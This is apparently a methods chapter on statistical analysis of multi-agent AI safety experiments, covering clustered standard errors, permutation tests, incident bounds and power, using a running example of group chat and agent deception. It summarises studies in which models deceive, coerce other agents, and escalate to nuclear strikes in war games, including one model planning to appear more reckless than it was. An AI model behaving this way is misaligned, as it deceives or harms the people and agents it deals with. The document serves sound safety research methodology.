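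Mixed models are useful for including features of individual agents or several levels at once, such as turns within agents within games, but they rely on more assumptions. The simple model above gives every pair of agents in a game the same correlation, and it cannot represent a negative correlation because a variance cannot be below zero. It also assumes that an explanatory variable has the same effect in every cluster. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) used such a model for 465 proposed code changes from 246 repositories. They could not let the effect vary by repository because the average repository contributed fewer than two changes.

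Game averages are the best choice for the running example because they need the fewest assumptions and lose no information that matters to the comparison. A cluster-robust standard error is more convenient if the analysis includes details of individual agents, but it needs more than ten games per arm to be reliable.

### Choosing the level of clustering

Researchers could cluster the same data by game, scenario, model or day. Abadie and colleagues reject the common rule of clustering wherever residuals are correlated and preferring larger clusters when in doubt. In a study of wages, residuals may be correlated within states, age groups and genders, so correlation alone cannot explain why economists cluster by state but not by gender.

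They argue that the study's design should determine whether researchers cluster standard errors. If the researchers repeated the study, different units might enter the sample or receive the treatment. Clustering is necessary if they sampled whole clusters from a larger population of clusters or assigned the treatment to clusters rather than to individual units. Otherwise, they should not cluster, even when doing so would change the standard error.

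Abadie and colleagues illustrated the argument with a simulated population of ten million units in 100 clusters. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half. They repeatedly drew units at random from the whole population and assigned each to the treatment with a coin toss. Confidence intervals from ordinary standard errors contained the true average effect, zero, 95% of the time. Clustered standard errors were several times larger, and their intervals contained zero every time. But if the 100 clusters were a sample from 1,000, the clustered standard errors would be correct. The data would look the same in both cases, so researchers could not tell from the data which standard error to use.

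In the running example, both criteria lead to clustering standard errors by game. The researchers switch the chat on or off for a whole game, and the games they run are a sample of all the games that could occur. The sampling reason still applies if they warn only some agents in each game, because the warning's effect might differ in new games.

It is less clear whether to cluster by scenario. If researchers use the chat in three scenarios and not in three others, they have assigned it by scenario and should cluster by scenario. If they run games with and without the chat in all six, the answer depends on whether their conclusion is about those six or about scenarios in general. When the clusters in the sample are the only ones of interest and the treatment varies within each, the clustered variance is too large. Abadie and colleagues correct it by subtracting a term based on how much the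 estimated effect differs between clusters.

Their advice on when not to cluster assumes no interference, meaning that one agent's treatment does not affect another agent's outcome. Interference is common among agents that talk to each other, so randomizing treatment separately for each agent is not enough to justify treating agents in the same game as independent.

### Tournaments

In a tournament, a game between models A and B belongs to both A's games and B's games, so the games do not divide into separate clusters. If researchers want to know how much these particular models escalate against each other, games that start afresh are independent observations. If they want to know how much language models escalate in general, the models are a sample too, and games that share a model are correlated. For example, an unusually aggressive model A would raise escalation in its games against both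 B and C.

Suppose six models play ten games in each of their 15 pairings, and each player's model accounts for 10% of the variance in escalation. The correlation between two games is then 0.1 if they share one model and 0.2 if they share both. Each game shares one model with 80 others and both models with nine, so the design effect is 1 + 80 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.2 = 10.8, and the 150 games provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. Running ten times as many games would raise that only to about 15, because there would still be only six models. Clustering by pairing would ignore the correlation between games that share only one model, and would give a design effect of only 2.8 (own calculations).

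Two-way clustering handles games with distinct roles, such as a buyer and a seller. Researchers calculate the cluster-robust variance three times and combine the results:

variance = variance clustered by buyer + variance clustered by seller − variance clustered by pairing

The subtraction is necessary because games with the same buyer and the same seller would otherwise count twice. Turkel and colleagues applied this method, which they credit to Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2011), to runs that shared a task or a model. On tasks that required changing a game's scene, agents' success rates were 6.4 points higher for each standard deviation increase in how many of the relevant objects they inspected before acting on them. The interval was 0.6 to 12.3 points when clustered by task and 0.5 to 12.3 when clustered by task and model, so adding clustering by model made almost no difference in this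 case.

Two-way clustering still treats a game in which A buys as independent of a game in which A sells to a different model. Dyadic clustering (a dyad is a pair) removes this gap by allowing correlation between any two games that have a model in common, whatever its role:

variance of an average = (1/n²) × sum of e_g × e_h over all games g and h that share at least one model

Here n is the number of games and e is a game's residual. The sum includes each game paired with itself and counts every other pair in both orders. Like other cluster-robust methods, this one needs many clusters, which here are models. It does not work in a tournament with three models, such as Payne's nuclear crisis games, because any two pairings of different models share a model.

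### Measured correlations

Published measurements range from no detectable correlation to enough correlation to triple the naive standard error. The last column of the table shows how many times larger the standard error becomes after allowing for clustering. For the rows from Zheng and colleagues and Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, this ratio is the square root of the design effect.

| Data | Records in one cluster | ρ | Factor for the standard error |
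|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, silent copies, Greenfield | 8 copies in one run | 0.129 | 1.38 |
| Zheng and colleagues, silent copies, Riverton | 8 copies in one run | 0.043 | 1.14 |
| Zheng and colleagues, talking copies, Greenfield | 8 copies in one run | −0.079 | 0.67 |
| Zheng and colleagues, talking copies, Riverton | 8 copies in one run | 0.034 | 1.11 |
| Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, pilot data | 3 models' reviews of one code change | 0.581 | 1.47 |
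| Turkel and colleagues | Tasks set in one virtual world | About 0 | 1.06 |
| Miller, DROP | Questions about one passage | Not reported | 3.05 |
| Miller, MGSM | Translations of one problem | Not reported | 1.88 |
| Miller, RACE-H | Questions about one passage | Not reported | 1.10 |

Accounting for dependence can change a study's conclusion. In the code-review study, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues tested whether AI agents use more tokens (the units of text that models process) to review lower-quality code. In a pilot with 45 code changes, each reviewed by three models, a pooled analysis that treated the reviews as independent gave a p-value of 0.044. Clustering by code change raised it to 0.19, and clustering by repository raised it to 0.25. A change that was hard for one model tended to be hard for all three, so their reviews were correlated even though the models did not influence each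 other. The effect may still be real, because in the main study of 465 changes, the researchers analyzed each model separately and found the predicted association for all three.

Results from tasks or questions that share a setting are not always correlated. Turkel and colleagues set their 84 tasks in only 11 virtual worlds, but success rates for tasks in the same world were no more similar than for tasks in different worlds. In Miller's data, the adjustment was much larger for DROP than for RACE-H, although both group several questions under one passage. According to Kaplan, a 2026 paper by Messing found that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

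The results of Zheng and colleagues are the closest to a multi-agent safety experiment. Surprisingly, the highest correlation, with a design effect of 1.91, was among copies that never talked to each other. The estimated correlations among copies that did talk were −0.079 and 0.034. Zheng and colleagues set the design effect to 1 when the estimated correlation was negative, which is a sensible precaution when nothing in the design would make agents differ from each other.

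These estimates measure whether copies in the same run changed their questionnaire answers by similar amounts. They do not measure whether the copies changed in the same direction or deceived together, so they do not show that agents remain independent after conversing. Averaging over all eight copies could also hide correlation within each half of the committee.

The estimates are also very imprecise. Even if the true correlation were zero, estimates would typically vary by about 0.07 with eight runs of eight copies and by about 0.09 with the five runs of the silent condition, so the 0.129 for silent copies could easily be chance. For the talking copies in Riverton, a 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.36, and at the upper end the design effect would be about 3.5 (own calculations). A low estimate of ρ from a few games therefore does not justify treating agents as independent, and it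 is safer to use a method that is valid for any ρ.

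## Drawing conclusions from few games

With ten or fewer games per arm, cluster-robust standard errors and the cluster bootstrap give confidence intervals that are too narrow and produce too many false positives.

### Why the usual methods are too optimistic

The cluster-robust formula compares each game with the observed average of its arm, which always lies closer to the observed games than the true average does, so the residuals are too small. With k games of equal size in an arm, the estimated variance is on average (k − 1)/k of the true variance. The standard error is also estimated from only k numbers, so it can be far too small if a few games happen to turn out alike, and the multiplier of 1.96 does not correct for this.

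For an arm with five runs, a 95% percentile bootstrap interval for the mean is only about 63% as wide as the t interval, and it contains the true mean about 85% of the time instead of 95% if the run results are normally distributed (own calculation). Suppose each run is reduced to one number, and these numbers have a standard deviation of s. The 95% t interval extends 2.78 × s/√5 to either side of their mean. The bootstrap interval spans the middle 95% of the resampled averages, which have a standard deviation of √(4/5) × s/√5, so it extends only about 1.75 × s/√5.

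With few runs, a bootstrap interval and an exact test can lead to different conclusions. Zheng and colleagues published both bootstrap intervals over runs and exact p-values for their questionnaire experiment. In Greenfield, copies that received only a private brief drifted 0.425 units less than copies that received nothing. The bootstrap interval, −0.825 to −0.050, excludes zero, but the exact test on five runs against three gives a p-value of 0.125.

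In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated AI evaluations with fewer than 100 observations and warns against using bootstrap intervals for samples that small. The accompanying software reports no statistics below 15 observations. A fixed limit is stricter than necessary, because some methods remain valid with fewer games, although they detect only large effects.

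### A trust experiment with five runs per cell

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) applies a cluster bootstrap to cells with as few as five runs. In the paper's game, four agents try to escape from a room, and each knows the answer to one of four puzzles. The team escapes when an agent volunteers the correct four-part password. Checking a teammate's puzzle costs one coin, and a wrong password kills the agent who submits it. If nobody volunteers in a round, a randomly chosen agent dies, so endless checking is also dangerous. Three of the agents are copies of the model being tested. The fourth, D, follows a script that determines in which games its answer is correct.

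Chen measured trust as a reduction in checking. For the baseline, each model played at least 50 games in which agents remembered nothing from earlier games. In the other conditions, agents kept a summary of past games, so each series of games counts as one run. Each model had five runs with a D that was always right and ten for each schedule of failures.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with a reliable D |
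|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 |

Chen correctly resampled whole runs, and the intervals for the first four models exclude zero. Intervals suited to five runs would be up to 1.6 times as wide. They would probably still exclude zero for drops of two to three and a half checks per game, but not for GPT-5.4-mini's drop. The paper's main table marks that drop as significant, although according to its appendix the interval includes zero. Five runs are too few to conclude that Gemini 2.5 Flash never learns to trust a reliable teammate.

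The paper also reports that consecutive failures cause more lasting suspicion than the same number of failures spread apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its later checks at D's puzzle when D failed in games 1 and 2, but 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Claude Opus 4.6 the shares were 53% and 37%. However, when the consecutive failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at D, less than after the separated failures. This doesn't refute the claim, because that average includes three games before D had failed. The confidence intervals Chen describes do not cover this comparison, although ten runs per schedule would be enough for an exact test and the logs are public.

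### Corrections for few games

The simplest correction is a t-test on the game averages. The standard error's multiplier in a 95% confidence interval grows as the number of games falls, from 1.96 with very many games to 2.31 with five per arm and 2.78 with three. The test assumes that the game averages are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when most games have no deception and a few have a lot.

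For a regression on individual records, researchers can use a bias-reduced standard error (CR2). It enlarges each game's residuals before summing and squaring them, which reverses the shrinkage that comes from measuring games against their own average. The enlargement makes the variance estimate right on average under a simple assumed model, usually one with independent records. In the running example, CR2 multiplies the sum of each game's residuals by √(10/9). This raises the standard error of the difference from 12.2 to 12.9 points, the same as in the t-test (own calculation).

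Researchers usually combine CR2 with degrees of freedom calculated from the design. If 20 games are split evenly between two arms, there are 18 degrees of freedom. If only two of the 20 games have the group chat, there are about 1.2 (own calculation), because nearly all the uncertainty comes from those two games.

The wild cluster bootstrap creates artificial data instead of resampling games:

1. Fit the model on the assumption that the treatment has no effect, and save the residuals.
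2. Toss a coin for each game, and either keep all of its residuals or reverse all their signs.
3. Add these residuals to the fitted values, repeat the analysis and record the t-statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics at least as large as the real one, ignoring their signs.

Reversing the signs for a whole game at once preserves the correlation between its agents. With k games in total, there are 2ᵏ patterns of signs, and reversing every sign in a pattern leaves the size of the t-statistic unchanged. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2/2ᵏ, which is about 0.06 for five games and 0.03 for six. The method is also unreliable when only one or two games received the treatment.

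Having few clusters can also limit a study with hundreds of results. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) combined 474 published comparisons between teams of language models and single models that sampled several answers or had matched resources. These comparisons came from only eight studies. Comparisons from one study often share a baseline, so each study is a cluster.

The pooled estimate was −0.195 in log odds, which corresponds to a fall in accuracy from 50% to about 45% when a team replaces a single model. The CR2 interval, based on 6.4 degrees of freedom, runs from −0.323 to −0.067. The range predicted for a new study is −0.515 to 0.125, so the next study could well favor teams.

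The wild cluster bootstrap gave a p-value of 2/256, or 0.008, the smallest possible with eight clusters. A sign test gives the same value because the average difference favored single models in all eight studies. But one of those averages was only −0.007. Excluding 48 comparisons in which the "team" was one model revising its own answer changes that average to 0.002 and raises the sign test's p-value to 0.07 (own calculation). The pooled estimate is more robust, staying between −0.233 and −0.145 whichever study is left out. However, six of the nine studies in the wider audit were themselves skeptical audits of multi-agent systems, and correcting for the small number of clusters cannot make them representative of the field.

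### Permutation tests

A permutation test relies on random assignment. If the group chat has no effect on any game, each game would have turned out the same with or without it. When researchers assign games to arms at random, every way of dividing the games is equally likely, so the test needs no assumption about how the results are distributed.

There are 184,756 ways to divide the running example's 20 games into two arms of ten. About 16% of these divisions produce a difference of at least 20 points in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.16 (own calculation). The t-test gave 0.14, and the uncorrected cluster-robust method gave 0.10.

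The number of possible divisions also limits how small the p-value can be. With three games per arm, the six games can be divided in 20 ways. Even if all three games with the chat show more deception than all three without it, swapping the arms gives an equally extreme result, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

| Games per arm | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value | False positive rate of the uncorrected method |
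|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 18% |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 14% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 12% |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 | 8% |

The last column comes from applying the cluster-robust formula, with a multiplier of 1.96, to normally distributed game averages (own calculations). With three games per arm, the uncorrected method gives a significant result 18% of the time when there is no effect, while the permutation test can't reach significance whatever the data. With four per arm, the permutation test reaches significance only if the two arms don't overlap, because the next most extreme result has a p-value of 4/70, or 0.057.

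When two arms have different numbers of runs, swapping their labels doesn't give another division of the same sizes, so the smallest p-value in a permutation test can come from a single division. Zheng and colleagues found a p-value of 0.0008 for conversation in Greenfield, which is 1 out of the 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five. All eight runs with conversation drifted more than any of the five without it.

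A significant permutation test does not always mean that the averages differ. If the chat makes games more variable without changing the average, the test can give a significant result too often, especially when the arm with fewer games is the more variable one.

### When no incident occurs

Safety researchers often study behavior that should never happen, and a small experiment may record no cases of it. A bootstrap confidence interval is useless then. If ten games had no incidents, every resample of them has none either, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The usual standard error is also zero.

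An exact bound comes from the probability of seeing nothing. If an incident occurs in a share p of games, then n independent games all pass without one with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model causes no incidents in ten games, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its incident rate is 26%. A model that causes an incident in one game out of four would still cause none in ten games about 6% of the time. The bound is 14% after 20 games without an incident and 2.5% after 120. For more than about 30 games, it is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of games.

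Here n must be the number of games. Setting n to 80, the number of agents in one arm of the running example, would give a bound of 3.7%, which is correct only if agents in the same game are independent.

Comparing two arms is just as hard. For binary outcomes, the permutation test is Fisher's exact test. If one arm has no incidents in ten games and the other has four in ten, the two-sided p-value is 0.09, and with five in ten it is still 0.03 (own calculations).

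### The nuclear crisis games

Payne's nuclear crisis study, published in February 2026, shows how much 21 games can establish. It tested three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. One player led State Alpha, which had more nuclear weapons, and the other led State Beta, which had the larger army.

Each player assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move, then both chose their actions at the same time. The player who chose the higher action on the escalation ladder generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Any action from nuclear signaling upward had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally rising one to three steps on the ladder, and only the player who had chosen it learned that the rise was unintended.

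Nine games used three scenarios without a deadline, and twelve used four scenarios with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Payne found a different strategic personality in each of the three models. He calls Claude a "calculating hawk" that escalated steadily but stopped short of all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 was restrained until it faced a deadline, and Gemini was unpredictable.

The table shows Fisher's exact tests of several of these differences (own calculations). Tactical nuclear use means reaching at least a limited nuclear strike on a military target. Each model has 14 player-games, because a game against itself counts twice.

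| Comparison | Counts | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Games won, Claude and Gemini | 8 of 12; 4 of 12 | 0.22 |
| Tactical nuclear use, Claude and GPT-5.2 | 12 of 14; 9 of 14 | 0.38 |
| Strategic nuclear threats, Claude and Gemini | 9 of 14; 4 of 14 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2's wins against Claude, without and with a deadline | 0 of 3; 3 of 3 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2's wins against both rivals, without and with a deadline | 0 of 4; 6 of 8 | 0.06 |
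| GPT-5.2's tactical nuclear use, without and with a deadline | 1 of 6; 8 of 8 | 0.003 |

None of the differences between models in the table is significant. The models may well differ, but there are too few games to show it. The p-value for GPT-5.2's reversal against Claude is the smallest possible when comparing three games with three others. The change in GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons is the only strong result. It is more striking because games with deadlines were shorter, averaging 11 turns instead of 22, so the model had fewer chances to cross the threshold.

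These tests don't account for some of the dependence in the data. Claude and Gemini played each other in six games, so a win for one is a loss for the other. Treating each of the 18 games between different models as a separate coin toss raises the p-value for their win records from 0.22 to 0.25. GPT-5.2's game against itself supplies two of its six player-games without a deadline. Counting that game once changes the comparison to one of five against eight of eight and raises the p-value from 0.003 to 0.007 (own calculations).

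The scenarios matter more because Payne attached deadlines to them, which leaves only seven units for a claim about deadlines in general. With three scenarios against four, a two-sided rank test can't give a p-value below 2/35, or 0.057. The data are good evidence that GPT-5.2 behaves differently in these two groups of scenarios, but much weaker evidence that deadlines are the reason.

Differences between the scenario texts could also explain the apparent deadline effect. The First Strike scenario, which has a deadline, tells both players that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Regime Survival, also with a deadline, says that "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation. The three scenario texts without deadlines don't mention nuclear weapons, so a model that followed these texts would use the weapons more often in the deadline games. The best evidence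 for a deadline effect is the Resource Race, which has a deadline but whose text describes a contest for minerals and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 used them there in every game it played, but it played only two. A better experiment would run every scenario both with and without a deadline.

GPT-5.2's mix of opponents also changed. It played Claude three times both with and without a deadline, but it played Gemini once without a deadline and five times with one.

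Accidents also complicate the counts. They occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games, and only ever made an action more severe. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the totals for each model's behavior include them. In both games where GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less severe action and an accident escalated it. An accident could also turn the forward deployment of nuclear weapons into a tactical strike, and the counts of tactical use don't separate such cases from deliberate strikes.

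Excluding the accidents, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war in one of its games, and the other two models never did. Claude's zero in 13 games is compatible with a true rate of up to 21% (own calculation), so the count alone can't establish that Claude has a firm limit. Claude's written reasoning is some evidence for one, since in one game it explained that a strategic threat shows resolve "without actually using strategic weapons".

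Claims about single turns have even less support than the number of turns implies. Payne reports that opponents backed down after two of GPT-5.2's seven nuclear actions, compared with one of Claude's twelve, and suggests that GPT-5.2's actions were more effective because they came as a surprise. Even if all 19 turns were independent, the p-value for this difference would be 0.52 (own calculation).

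One broad finding holds up even with 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 (95%), and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to almost 100%. A game counts toward this figure if either player used them even once. According to the forum post, such actions made up at most 11% of any model's choices.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), leaves out this caution. It calls the 21 games "21 simulated nuclear crisis scenarios", although there were seven scenarios, and presents the deadline effect as one of the most policy-relevant findings.

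Some findings need no significance test, because a single transcript is enough to show that a model can do something. Gemini deliberately launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn of a game. On the last turn of the Resource Race, GPT-5.2 noted that it was behind with no turns left to recover, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and chose a nuclear strike. This shows that the model can give a deadline as its reason for using nuclear weapons. It doesn't prove that the deadline caused the choice, since, as Payne notes, a model's stated reasoning may be a rationalization. In another game, Gemini planned to exploit an accident by letting its opponent believe that Gemini was more reckless than it was.

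Even a claim that a model never does something depends on the number of games. No model chose any of the eight concession options in about 650 choices. Those choices came from 21 games, so even if the games are independent, concessions could occur in up to 13% of such games (own calculation).

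## Power and the number of games

With ten games per arm, the running example can reliably detect an effect only if it is at least about twice the observed 20 points. Researchers can calculate this minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a design detects with a stated power (usually 80%), before running any games.

### The minimum detectable effect

Suppose researchers reduce each game to one number, such as the share of agents who deceived. Let k be the number of games per arm, and s the standard deviation of these numbers within an arm. The standard error of the difference between the two arms' means is s × √(2/k).

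If the true effect were exactly at the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors, about half of all experiments would find a larger difference and half a smaller one, so power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Therefore:

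minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2/k) ≈ 4 × s/√k

With few games, the t-test has a higher threshold, so the minimum detectable effect is larger than this formula gives. The table accounts for this (own calculations). Its last column uses the running example, where the share of deceiving agents has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across games.

| Games per arm | Minimum detectable effect, in standard deviations | In the running example |
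|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 58 points |
| 10 | 1.3 | 38 points |
| 20 | 0.9 | 26 points |
| 30 | 0.7 | 21 points |
| 60 | 0.5 | 15 points |
| 100 | 0.4 | 11 points |

With five games per arm, the group chat would have to raise deception from 40% to 98% for the experiment to detect it reliably. Detecting a true effect of 20 percentage points requires about 34 games per arm. With ten games per arm, the power to detect it is about 31%, far below the 73% calculated by treating 80 agents as independent.

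Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives a single-agent example, in which detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same calculation to methods that let AI agents improve their own software. The median gap between methods in nine papers was 3.4 points, which takes between 5 and 23 independent runs per method to detect, depending on the benchmark. A gap of 1.2 points takes between 33 and 181 runs.

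The calculation needs a value for s, which usually comes from a pilot. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends pilot data from the language model itself, because models' answers vary much less than people's. A small pilot gives only a rough value. If the running example were a pilot with 20 games, a 95% confidence interval for s would run from about 22 to 43 points, and detecting a 20-point effect could take anywhere from 20 to 72 games per arm (own calculation).

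When each game has a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether any incident occurred, the rates themselves determine the variance:

games per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing an incident rate of 10% from one of 30% takes about 60 games per arm, or about 70 with Fisher's exact test. With ten games per arm, the rate would have to rise from 10% to about 78% for Fisher's test to detect it with 80% power (own calculations).

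Researchers should choose the effect they want to detect before they see any results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises setting it to the smallest change that would alter a decision, rather than the difference the researchers hope to report. In a safety experiment, that could be the smallest rise in deception that would stop a developer from giving its agents a group chat.

A large study can detect small average effects but miss large effects in individual cells. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one AI agent can persuade, deceive or coerce another, for example into approving a proposal that breaks data protection rules. Averaged over all pairs of models and three environments, the design detects effects of 2 to 3 percentage points. In a cell with one pair of models, one scenario and 40 games per arm, it has less than 80% power for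 any effect below 40 points, after correction for 216 tests. Smith and colleagues therefore base their conclusions from these smaller samples on the averages.

### More agents or more games

Adding agents to each game is often easier than running more games, but it increases power less, because ten games with a ρ of 0.1 provide at most as much information as 100 independent agents, however many agents play in each. The table shows how this limit affects the minimum detectable effect for deception rates near 50% (own calculations).

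| Games per arm | Agents per game | Agent records per arm | Effective sample size per arm | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 47 | 31 points |
| 10 | 16 | 160 | 64 | 26 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 | 22 points |
| 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 100 | 21 points |
| 20 | 8 | 160 | 94 | 21 points |
| 40 | 8 | 320 | 188 | 15 points |

Doubling the number of games from 10 to 20 improves precision as much as adding an unlimited number of agents to the original 10 games. A larger group may also behave differently, so adding agents can change what the experiment measures as well as its precision.

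Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, showed that a trial with a fixed number of clusters has a minimum detectable difference no matter how many people each cluster contains. Their method also gives a quick check of whether a design is feasible:

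minimum clusters per arm = sample size per arm with independent individuals × ρ

Detecting a rise in deception from 40% to 60% requires 97 independent agents per arm. If ρ is 0.1, at least ten games per arm are needed, and if it is 0.3, at least 30, however many agents play in each game. With eight agents per game, the requirement rises to 21 and 38 games per arm, found by multiplying 97 by the design effect and dividing by eight (own calculations). *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) describes multiplying by the design effect as the simplest approach, and points out that its assumptions don't always hold.

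Underestimating ρ reduces power more when there are fewer clusters. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a trial with five clusters per arm that is planned for 80% power assuming a ρ of 0.005 has 70.8% power if the true ρ is 0.01. With 20 clusters per arm, it has 77.7%.

More records per unit help when most of the noise lies within units. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a worked example by Miller in which sampling more answers to each question reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. The same applies to a multi-agent experiment when agents in a game decide almost independently, because a few agents then give a poor measurement of the game's average.

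### Power by simulation

Formulas assume simple designs, but many experiments have several models, unequal games or outcomes that are mostly zero. Researchers can then estimate power by simulating the whole experiment:

1. Choose a true effect, and decide how much games, scenarios and agents vary.
2. Generate the data for one artificial experiment. In the running example, this means drawing a probability of deception for each game, adding the effect in the arm with the chat, and then drawing eight agents per game.
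3. Analyze the artificial data with exactly the test planned for the real data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The power is the share of artificial experiments with a significant result.
5. Set the effect to zero and repeat. The share of significant results is now the false positive rate, which should be about 5%.
6. Change the number of games and the assumed variation, and see how the power changes.

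Step 5 can reveal an invalid analysis before researchers spend money on games. If the planned test ignores dependence within games, for example, it will seem powerful in step 4 but produce too many false positives in step 5.

Some simulations show that a design is too small for its usual purpose. *SPRING-5* (2026) is a benchmark that compares how much AI agents' work costs under different ways of repairing the documentation of their software tools. Its independent units are families of tools. In simulations with 20 families, the benchmark detected a true difference of 0.10 in the cost ratio only 19% of the time, and 80% power required about 162 families.

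Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested an earlier finding that teams of agents outperform a single agent when the underlying model is weak but do worse when it is strong. They planned to compare teams with single agents across 18 combinations of model and customer service task type, and to measure how steeply the teams' advantage falls as the model's ability rises. They simulated 400 experiments for each setting. The power was 94% if the advantage fell by 3 points for every 10-point rise in ability, and 74% if it fell by 2 points. They therefore planned to interpret a null result as a fall of less than 2 points. The accuracy of these power estimates depends on the simulation's assumptions about variation.

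The main analysis, with 12 usable cells, estimated a fall of 4.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.1 points to a rise of 6.8. The simulation had included only variation between tasks, but real cells also differed because some models did unusually well or badly on particular types of task. The cells scattered around the fitted line 18.6 times as much as variation between tasks would produce. Yang and Shi concluded that they could not interpret the null result as planned. The planned interpretation would have been too strong even if the simulation had been right, because an experiment with 74% power to detect a fall of 2 points misses a real fall of that size about a quarter of the time.

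### Pairing games

Researchers can gain power without running more games by pairing them. They run each scenario, or each saved starting position, once in each arm, and calculate one difference per pair, which removes whatever affects both arms equally. If r is the correlation between the two games in a pair, the standard error becomes:

standard error of the average difference = s × √(2(1 − r)/k)

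For large experiments, a correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of games needed. With ten pairs and the running example's standard deviation, it reduces the minimum detectable effect from 38 to about 29 points. However, pairing also leaves the t-test with nine degrees of freedom instead of 18, which slightly reduces power. With ten pairs, pairing therefore improves power only if r is above about 0.12 (own calculations). Pairing has no benefit if all games use the same scenario and starting position, as in the running example, because the games in a pair are then no more alike than any other two games.

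Sharing a random seed may make two games more alike, but it is less dependable than sharing a scenario. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, Lamberti (2026) ran 36 coding tasks with two kinds of feedback and gave both runs in a pair the same seed when the model ran on a local computer. Commercial services don't always allow this, and the seeds set by Yang and Shi's benchmark had no effect on the hosted models they used. Even with a shared seed, two games can diverge as soon as one message differs.

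In paired experiments, researchers often give each pair its own average in a regression (a pair fixed effect) and cluster the standard errors by the unit they randomized, which here would be the game. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2021) proved in *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* that this halves the estimated variance when all units have the same number of records. After the regression removes the pair's average, the residuals of the two games are equal in size and opposite in sign, so they contain only one piece of information, which clustering by game counts twice. In large samples, a test at the 5% threshold then has a false positive rate of 16.5%.

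Clustering by pair solves the problem, and so does a t-test on one difference per pair. Failing to cluster by pair is common in economics. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar found nine paired experiments, of which eight clustered by the randomized unit and one did not cluster at all. When they reanalyzed 372 regressions with pair fixed effects, clustering by pair, the number of significant effects fell from 162 to 109.

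### What low power does to published findings

Low power causes researchers to miss real effects. *EAIR* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated companies, reports an experiment in which the agents' attribution errors rose by 25 percentage points when a colleague exercised power. Of 24 pairs of games, seven got worse and one got better, which gives a p-value of 0.07. The exact test for such pairs uses only the eight that changed, so all eight would have had to get worse for a significant result. A 25-point rise would matter if it is real, but the experiment was too small to show whether it is.

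Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. In the running example, a difference must be about 27 points to be significant in a typical experiment with ten games per arm. If the true effect is 20 points, most significant results therefore overstate it, averaging about 34 points. If the true effect is only 5 points, the power is about 7%. Significant results then exaggerate the effect about sixfold, and roughly one in seven has the wrong sign, making the chat appear to reduce deception when it actually increases it (own calculations). *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a similar example by Gelman and Carlin, in which a study with 6% power exaggerates significant effects by a factor of 9.7 on average and gets the sign wrong in 24% of them.

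Small samples can also reverse a ranking. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared combinations of a coding agent and a language model. With three runs drawn from each of two combinations, the weaker combination came out ahead in 28 to 44% of all possible draws.

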